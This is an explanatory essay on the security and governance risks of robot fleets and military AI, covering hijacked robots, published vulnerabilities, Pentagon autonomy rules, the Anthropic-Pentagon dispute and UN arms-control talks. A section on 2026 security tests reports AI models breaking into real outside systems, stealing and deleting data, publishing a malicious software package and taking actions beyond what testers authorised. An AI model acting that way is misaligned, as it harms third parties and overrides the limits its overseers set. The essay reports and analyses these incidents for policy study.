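Davidson thinks using two independent AI developers would provide much of the benefit. One company's model could control a robot while the other company's model could shut it down, and each company could check the other's models for hidden loyalties.

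Adding more safeguards against a coup doesn't always help. Rulers have long divided their armed forces so that no one commander can seize power, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control of AI works only if no single group can block every way of regaining control. Suppose a country has three ways to recover its robots. The first needs both the defence ministry and supplier A to cooperate, the second needs parliament and supplier A, and the third needs the supreme court and supplier B. A president who controlled supplier A and the court could block all three. Adding a fourth way that also needed supplier A wouldn't help, because the president could block that too.

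Forethought accepts that some rules could slow the military's adoption of AI, and prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. A leader might remove the safeguards before attempting a coup, but Davidson and colleagues reply that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Some protections, such as conditions in a supplier's contract, would also be hard for a leader to remove alone, and other powerful people would have reason to resist the attempt.

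## Hijacked and misused robots

Coup plotters would use robots they already command. Most criminals, terrorists and foreign spies command none, so they have to break into someone else's or get their own. The civilian-first path would give them more machines to break into, while the military-first path would put more weapons and trained operators within their reach.

### Why civilian fleets are the larger target

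In early 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a games controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He could have watched live video, switched on microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead.

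Azdoufal got into so many homes because robots of the same model usually share software and servers. A flaw that exposes one machine can therefore expose them all. Makers also send updates over the internet, and anyone who took over that channel could change the software on thousands of robots overnight.

Security varies widely between robot owners. Amazon can pay specialists to protect its warehouses, while a small warehouse that rents a dozen robots probably relies on the supplier, and a family with a robot vacuum can't pay for specialists. Small warehouses and homes also have few people watching the robots, and usually nobody monitors a vacuum.

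Civilian industry isn't a single target, though. Breaking into every robot vacuum in a country wouldn't help an attacker control a mine's trucks, unless both ran on the same robot foundation model.

### Flaws in robots already on sale

Researchers have found serious flaws in several popular robots, and the makers' responses have varied widely.

| Robot | What an intruder could do | What the maker did |
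|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo vacuum | Watch, listen and map homes | Answered within 24 hours and closed the gap by 11 February 2026 |
| Shark vacuums | Send commands to other people's vacuums | Fixed it in July 2026, about four months after the report |
| Unitree Go1 robot dog | Use the camera and control its movement | Called it a vulnerability, not a backdoor |
| Four later Unitree models, 2025 | Take complete control from nearby | Stopped replying, then promised fixes once the flaw was public |
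| Unitree G1 humanoid, 2026 | Take complete control from nearby | Responded quickly and released a fix |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60 robot dog | Steer it, watch its cameras and lock out the operator | No reported fix by early December 2026 |

Keller, writing for the Swiss retailer Digitec, describes DJI's response. The Shark flaw was potentially much bigger. The researcher who found it watched one region of the company's cloud network for a day and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of the devices responded in a way that suggested they might accept commands, although he took control only of a vacuum he had bought. He told the company in March, but the flaw was still open when *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) publicised it on 17 July. The researcher recorded a fix three days later. There is no public evidence that criminals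 used the flaw.

Unitree, the Chinese company that makes some of the cheapest humanoids, has had repeated security problems. In 2025 researchers identified 1,919 of its Go1 robot dogs that a flaw could expose, including some at universities such as MIT and Princeton, according to ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media*. In a statement carried by TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a key to an outside company's service.

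Later that year another flaw turned up in two of Unitree's robot dogs and two of its humanoids. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, explains that all four share firmware (the software built into a device). The researchers warned that an infected robot could infect others nearby, creating a network of hijacked robots. They also worried about a police force in Nottinghamshire, England, that was testing one of the affected dogs. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the researchers tried to warn the police but got no answer.

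Unitree handled the 2026 flaw much better and paid the researcher who reported it $6,700. The researcher thought an infected robot could infect others nearby, but he had tested this on only two robots in one room. An infection that needs robots to be close together would spread much more easily through a factory full of humanoids than between homes.

The Vision 60 is the exception in the table because armed forces use it. A military customer evidently doesn't guarantee good security.

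Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises a database of known flaws that a group of robot hackers published on 2 December 2026. About half of the 255 flaws specific to robots (127) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. The group judged that 81 of the 255 could seriously endanger people. These numbers are little help in judging which sector is safest. Researchers study Unitree's robots partly because they can afford them, but few can buy a mining truck to take apart, so a short list of known flaws in mining trucks may only mean that few people have looked.

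Robots run by language models can also inherit those models' weakness to manipulation, as Perlo and colleagues point out.

### The robot as an insider

Companies call an employee who abuses access to a building or computer system an "insider threat". A hijacked robot could abuse its access in the same way, because it is already inside and people are used to seeing it move around. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American think tank RAND, develops this comparison. It focuses mainly on a future in which attackers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and in which a single software update could make millions of capable robots serve an enemy.

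The harm they describe grows with the attacker's resources:

- **Individuals** might use robots to stalk someone, extort money or commit an assault with less risk of injury or arrest. At worst they might cause one mass-casualty event.
- **Organised groups** might threaten their opponents, then carry out a series of assaults or an anonymous terror campaign.
- **States** might begin by threatening officials and their families, and end with something close to general war. Vermeer and colleagues think a misaligned AI could also coordinate attacks on this scale.

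Their most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the motorways and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping. Repairs could be slow if robots had already replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

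The difficult part would be obtaining explosives and loading them onto many machines unnoticed, and today's robots couldn't do much of that work. Blocking roads is far more plausible, since a hijacker would only have to make driverless vehicles stop. The paper gives no probabilities for these scenarios, and accepts that in most settings the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks.

It also leaves out robots that a hostile country builds and sends to war itself. The paper is good evidence that a large civilian fleet creates a new danger, but not that such a fleet is more dangerous than a robot army.

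Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies in a three-layer pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design. For example, a malfunctioning robot should be able to move to a safe place and wait there. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is laws and incentives, which range from makers' liability for damage to bans on the most dangerous combinations of features, such as weapons on civilian robots.

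They would also give each robot only the abilities its job requires, because an intruder can do much less with a hacked vacuum than with a hacked humanoid. This advice is sensible but conflicts with the business case for humanoids, which companies sell as one body for many jobs. The restrictions would depend on the place. A cleaning robot might be fine in an ordinary office, need extra rules on a military base and be banned from the Oval Office.

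Some of their other suggestions would be hard to apply to existing fleets. They suggest that robots might accept updates only while plugged in at an authorised charging station, and wireless signals only from authorised controllers. Such rules would close off many routes for an attacker. But a mining truck can't work without its wireless link, and an encrypted link is only as secure as the system that decides who is authorised, as when DJI's servers wrongly treated Azdoufal as authorised.

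### AI agents that broke into real systems

In 2026 several AI models entered outside companies' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic (2026) describes four such incidents with its Claude models. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computer. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left them connected.

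Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name was similar to the fictional one's and attacked it, downloading user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers worldwide use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. A third model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

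Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case, in which testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access but the model took actions they hadn't authorised, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

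No robot fleet was seized in the four incidents Anthropic describes, but the incidents matter for robots because ordinary servers run many fleets. An intruder who controlled the server that dispatches a mine's trucks wouldn't have to hack each truck. Robot makers also build their software partly from public packages like the one Mythos 5 imitated, so a malicious package could reach robots that nobody had attacked directly.

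Even after getting into a server, the agent would have to learn how the dispatch software works and move the machines before the staff noticed. A truck with its own obstacle sensors might still brake for a person in its path, whatever commands the server sent.

The models in these tests had been told to hack something, and Anthropic had removed the safeguards that its released models have. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what a criminal could do with a model without safeguards than of what an ordinary AI assistant would do unprompted. Each of Anthropic's runs lasted 10 to 34 hours without a person directing the steps. A criminal group with similar models could try many fleets at once and would need only one to be badly protected.

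Companies can also use the same models to find their own flaws before attackers do, but this protects customers only if somebody fixes the flaws. If robot makers fix half of their known flaws while AI developers fix nine in ten, faster discovery could help attackers more in robotics than elsewhere.

### Foreign suppliers

A foreign supplier may be able to take control of its robots without hacking them, because customers already let it update them. Vermeer and colleagues worry that if Chinese firms became the main suppliers of robots to the United States, China could use the robots for spying, sabotage and cyberattacks. Chinese companies already make most of the world's humanoids and many of the parts in other countries' robots.

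On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots for sale. National security agencies had warned that "malign actors" might spy through the robots or commandeer them remotely. Their evidence included the vacuum flaw from early 2026 and both Unitree flaws from 2025, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*, the agencies also noted that some countries forbid companies to tell customers about security flaws. A government could then learn of a flaw and exploit it while the robots' owners were unaware of it.

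These are good reasons for caution, but none of the cited incidents shows a foreign government taking over robots. Country of origin is also a poor guide to careless mistakes, since SharkNinja and Ghost Robotics are both American. A ban on foreign robots makes more sense as protection against deliberate sabotage, which even a careful buyer might not detect.

The ban covers non-exempt robots from every foreign country, but not models the regulator had already approved. A security executive quoted in ClearanceJobs' *FCC blocks new foreign made robots over security risks* (2026) said that the robots already in American networks have the same remote access and depend on the same kind of updates as the banned ones. Stopping those updates would leave known flaws unfixed, so the regulator still allows many updates. Owners therefore have to keep trusting the supplier they were warned about or replace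 the robots.

### How military drones reach criminals and armed groups

Armed groups that can get their own drones don't need to hijack them. Haugstvedt and Jacobsen (2020), in *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?*, counted 440 cases of non-state groups using armed drones, nearly all since 2016. Many involved Islamic State, which dropped small bombs from shop-bought drones in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2017 that the group had flown 70 drones in a single day during the battle for Mosul, nearly halting the Iraqi advance.

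Criminals later began using armed drones too. Mexico's defence ministry counted 5 attacks with explosive-carrying drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. Colombia's defence ministry counted 115 drone attacks in 2024. The jump in Mexico from 5 to 107 came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so that war can't have caused it. Cartels could buy farm and camera drones and add explosives themselves. A civilian-first path wouldn't prevent this kind of attack, and cheaper civilian drones might make it more common.

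Large robot armies could still make the problem worse in several ways.

**Captured and sold weapons.** Iraq's prime minister said his forces lost 2,300 Humvees when Islamic State took Mosul in 2014. An army that collapsed with tens of thousands of drones in its depots could arm a militia just as quickly. Robots are easier to lock remotely than ordinary vehicles. When Russian troops stole farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol in 2022, the dealer disabled it remotely. But a cheap attack drone may have no such lock, and a remote lock gives hackers another target.

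**Copied designs.** UN experts reported in 2018 that an attack drone used by the Houthis in Yemen was virtually identical to an Iranian model. Software is even easier to copy than an airframe. A drone with terminal guidance carries the program that steers it to its target, and a group that captured one and extracted the program could put it on its own drones. The group's pilots would then need less skill, and jamming would protect their victims less well.

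**Trained operators.** The Washington Post reported that in late 2024 Ukrainian intelligence sent about 20 drone operators and 150 FPV drones to rebels in Syria. In 2025, Intelligence Online reported that Ukraine and Mexico were investigating whether cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly them. Such cases seem rare, but a few trained people can pass on the skill. If an army trained 50,000 pilots and one in a thousand later worked for criminals, the criminals would have 50 instructors.

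### Do armies' defences help civilians?

Armies that face drones also learn to stop them, and some of their methods could protect civilians. Ukraine listens for incoming drones with a network of thousands of cheap microphones, and shoots some down with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, compared with about $4 million for an American Patriot missile. A city could afford these defenses much more easily than Patriot missiles, though debris from a drone shot down over a street could still kill someone.

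Jamming works against most shop-bought drones, but it can also disrupt phones and navigation nearby. It doesn't stop the fibre-optic and self-steering drones that armies have developed in response, and those drones can also spread beyond armies.

Civilians also have many more places to protect than an army, which can concentrate its defences along a front. A criminal can choose any stadium, prison or power station. If it cost $500,000 a year to protect one site, protecting 10,000 would cost $5 billion a year. Even armies leave some sites poorly defended. Russia had spent more than three years learning to defend itself against drones when, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into the country on lorries and attacked several air bases far from the front.

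None of this equipment would do much against a hijacked robot inside a warehouse or a home. Owners need prompt security fixes, separate networks and a way to stop the machine by hand. Armies could help by demanding better security from companies that also sell to civilians, although, judging by the Vision 60, they don't always do so.

### Comparing the two paths

The harm from hijacking is roughly the number of machines, times the share an attacker controls, times the harm each one does. Suppose civilian owners have 2 million robots and an attacker takes over 1% of them, or 20,000. Suppose also that an army has 50,000 armed robots with better security, so the attacker gets only 0.1% of them, or 50. The total harm would be equal if each armed robot did 400 times as much damage as each civilian robot.

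| | Civilian-first path | Military-first path |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | Potentially many millions | Fewer ground robots, but millions of drones |
| Ease of hijacking | Often easy, with many fixes slow or missing | Usually harder, though some robots use commercial networks |
| Other ways to get them | Anyone can buy one | Capture, theft, sale or copying |
| Harm per machine | Mostly spying, stoppages and collisions | Often lethal by design |

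An armed drone could easily be 400 times as harmful as a robot vacuum, whose main danger is its camera, but the ratio would be much lower for a driverless car or lorry, which can kill several people in a crowd. The comparison therefore depends more on how many civilian robots are heavy, fast and allowed near people than on how many there are in total. Mining trucks and warehouse robots mostly work away from the public.

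Drones used by cartels and insurgents have already killed people, while the known takeovers of civilian robots have mostly been researchers' demonstrations. For the next few years, the spread of armed drones therefore looks deadlier than hijacking, and large robot armies would probably add to the danger from armed machines. Hijacking could become the greater danger if companies put millions of strong, dexterous humanoids into homes and workplaces while half of the known flaws in robots still had no confirmed fix.

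## Rules and safeguards in military and civilian deployment

A hijacked or faulty robot is less dangerous if someone outside the organisation that owns it can inspect it, demand a fix or order it to stop. Civilian machines face more of these checks than military ones. Mining companies and robotaxi operators answer to regulators, insurers and courts, while armed forces mostly approve, test and investigate their own weapons.

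### What civilian owners and makers have to show

In Western Australia, a company that runs a mine must keep people as safe as is reasonably practicable. A court can use the state's code of practice for driverless trucks as evidence of what the company should have done, though the code itself isn't law. Inspectors can order dangerous work to stop, and a manager who knowingly disregards a deadly danger can go to prison. Mines must also report serious incidents, and the regulator publishes summaries that outside researchers can use to study what went wrong with driverless trucks.

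The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires more safety work before the sale. Makers must assess the risks, document how the design deals with them and declare that the machine meets the requirements. They can do this themselves for most machines, but an outside body must assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. Lawyers may dispute whether that includes a model that stops learning before the sale. Self-driving mobile machines must, where relevant, let a supervisor stop them remotely. The regulation exempts machines built specially for armies or the police.

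Road vehicles face stricter rules in some places. California requires separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public. A company must also show it can pay $5 million in damages and must report collisions. The state can restrict or suspend a permit, as it did for Waymo's driving on freeways.

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, shows how these powers work together. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and settled with the woman. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis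 about a year later.

Other places require much less. Texas required no state permit when Aurora's driverless lorries began operating there in 2025, although it passed a permit law soon afterwards. No American agency has to approve a humanoid robot before a factory buys one. RAND's proposals for robots, such as bans on arming civilian models, would go well beyond most current law.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

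The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), treats a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone activates it, even if a person is watching and could step in.

The directive calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The quoted phrase has never had a clear definition, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

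A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass these steps:

1. Three senior officials approve the idea before formal development begins. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts.
3. They show that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator.
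4. Senior officials approve it again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.
5. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the approvals start again.

Step 5 matters a great deal for machine learning. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do badly on pictures of Russia or Germany. But an army in a war like Ukraine's might want to change its software every few weeks, and two rounds of senior approval each time would be hard to sustain.

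A weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship against missiles or drones doesn't need the senior review if a person supervises it and it targets objects, not people. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover unarmed machines or cyber weapons, the latter of which Dubber and Lazar consider more dangerous than robots. The EU's civilian rules exempt military machines, so an unarmed robot that carries an army's supplies can fall outside the best-known military and civilian rules, though ordinary military safety rules would still apply.

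Outsiders can't easily tell how well the Defense Department's reviews of lethal autonomous weapons work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of questions about them that got few answers.

### The January memo and the order to rewrite the directive

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. His new AI strategy called for adoption at "wartime speed". Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that the strategy also called for removing bureaucratic barriers and for using AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

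Directive 3000.09 stayed in force, but President Trump ordered a rewrite in June. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the president's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. No new version appears to have become public by early December.

Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth that a rushed rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their own judgement (Gallego, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon is pressing ahead with its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo sets near-term deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, 2026).

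Weaker rules may not speed up military adoption of AI much. Paul Scharre, a researcher who writes about military AI, argues in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that slow purchasing and a culture that resists change delay the Pentagon more than ethics policies do. He wants faster adoption, but also rules and testing, because armies need weapons that work as intended.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

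Hegseth's "any lawful use" order soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military already used on classified networks. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop the bans, and it refused on the 26th. In early March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from a court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

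Anthropic said AI isn't yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. Proposals for law-following military AI aim to let a model stop a coup by refusing an order, but a commander may fear that a model could also refuse an order in battle.

Courts have so far split, partly because Hegseth made the designations under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the danger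 that "overly constrained" models might shut down during an important operation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

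The dispute suggests that a supplier's conditions are a weak check when competitors want the contract. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth's deadline expired. Its national security chief said the models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into weapons. But a model in a data centre can still help to plan attacks. American forces reportedly used Claude for this in Iran within hours of the Pentagon announcing that it was blacklisting Anthropic. Another drawback of a supplier's veto is that voters can't remove the company's executives.

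### Proposals for a legal minimum of human involvement

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but only Congress can change a law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law and make its requirements more specific. Liang lists the main ones:

- People must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack, with a fail-safe that allows manual control.
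- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The Senate bill mostly supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to use them more. It would also give the Pentagon's independent testing office an important role, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress.

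Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving an operator at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to defences that must react immediately. The group also wants suppliers to document a model's known failures before they can win a contract.

Five seconds might be enough to notice that a weapon has locked onto the wrong vehicle, but probably not to find out who is inside. The five-second rule would also let one person approve 720 attacks an hour, which leaves little room for judgement. Limiting how many weapons each person supervises would address this more directly. Still, compliance with the five-second rule is easy to check in a weapon's records, whereas officials can keep disagreeing about what level of judgement is "appropriate".

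### The UN talks

A law in one country doesn't bind its rivals. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026.

In October, 50 countries, including France, Germany and Brazil, asked for a firm mandate to negotiate. Under the Irish-led plan, experts would meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. The United States preferred to let each country set its own controls within existing humanitarian law.

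The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft weakened over the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a binding protocol. By Friday night the "protocol" had become "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions, but Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, so the account is not neutral, but the final wording is not in dispute.

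Governments at UN talks on killer robots agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who called the agreement a significant achievement but admitted that it could be seen as falling short. Voluntary declarations have lost support. According to Hiebert, only 35 of the 85 countries at the latest summit on responsible military AI signed its declaration, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused.

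### Can arms control limit software?

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help lead arms control for military AI, and earlier treaties offer some methods to adapt. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to each other's nuclear bases. Governments could similarly declare how many large armed drones they own and let inspectors count them. They could also ban particular designs, set up hotlines for accidents and agree on minimum tests.

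The usual objection to limits on autonomous weapons is that they are hard to verify, because autonomy is mostly software and inspectors can't count it as they count missiles. Roy Hill, for example, made its mining trucks driverless without replacing them. An inspector who sees a remotely operated drone can't know what software it will run the next day. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the installed program with a declared version, but this would help only with the drones they were shown, and the army could load another program afterwards. The army also has a good reason to hide its code, because an enemy who studied it could learn to fool the weapon.

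Rules can sometimes work without inspections. The convention that governs the Geneva talks banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them widely, and the ban seems to have held. But armies gave up little by accepting it, whereas autonomy helps a drone hit its target despite jamming. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. States would probably be similarly tempted to break a ban on autonomous weapons. Limits on visible hardware seem easier to enforce, though they would do less to keep people in control.

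### Which path leaves more checks?

The military column below describes mainly the United States, which publishes more about its rules than China or Russia.

| Check | Civilian machines | Military robots |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Often by the maker, with outside approval for some vehicles and safety parts | Realistic tests and two senior approvals for many autonomous weapons |
| Incident reporting | Serious accidents go to a regulator, which may publish them | Mostly internal, with a database proposed in the Senate |
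| Outside inspection | Government inspectors, insurers and independent researchers | Congress and the military's own inspectors |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets, but researchers can buy many of the machines | Tests and failures are often classified |
| Liability | Victims can sue the maker or owner | Courts rarely allow claims over combat |
| Power to recall | A regulator can halt a fleet against the owner's wishes | In practice, the government that relies on the robots |

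Civilian checks are stronger mainly because the people who enforce them don't depend on the machines, whereas a government at war can't easily do without its army's drones. Removing AI that the military relies on is difficult in practice. The Pentagon called Claude a security risk and ordered its removal, but still allowed up to 180 days to replace it.

Secrecy also weakens the other military checks. Few outsiders can search a classified weapon for flaws the way researchers searched Unitree's robots, and Congress can't ask about failures it hasn't heard of.

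These advantages depend on governments using their powers, and that would be harder if a city relied on one company's robots for its food. In a dictatorship, regulators and courts may not protect people from the army or from a favoured company.

### Where armies may be stricter

Armies run some checks that civilian companies seldom have to. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against a clever enemy, while companies have sold robot vacuums and robot dogs that a single researcher could hack. Many armies also review whether a new weapon is legal before they use it. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires this review of the countries that joined it, and the United States does it even though it hasn't joined.

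An army can also stop using a weapon it no longer trusts. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Scharre writes that after the second incident, the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. This added little risk because Iraq's air force was hardly flying. The decision would have been far harder against an enemy with thousands of drones.

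Under command responsibility, a military officer can go to prison for crimes by subordinates if the officer knew or should have known about them and failed to act, which is a broader liability than most company directors face. Lawyers disagree about how this applies to robots, since a machine can't commit a crime. Prosecutors might win a conviction against an officer who launched a weapon knowing that it couldn't tell soldiers from civilians, but they would struggle if the software failed in a way nobody had predicted. The victim of a similar fault in a civilian robot could often still get compensation, because many countries hold manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness.
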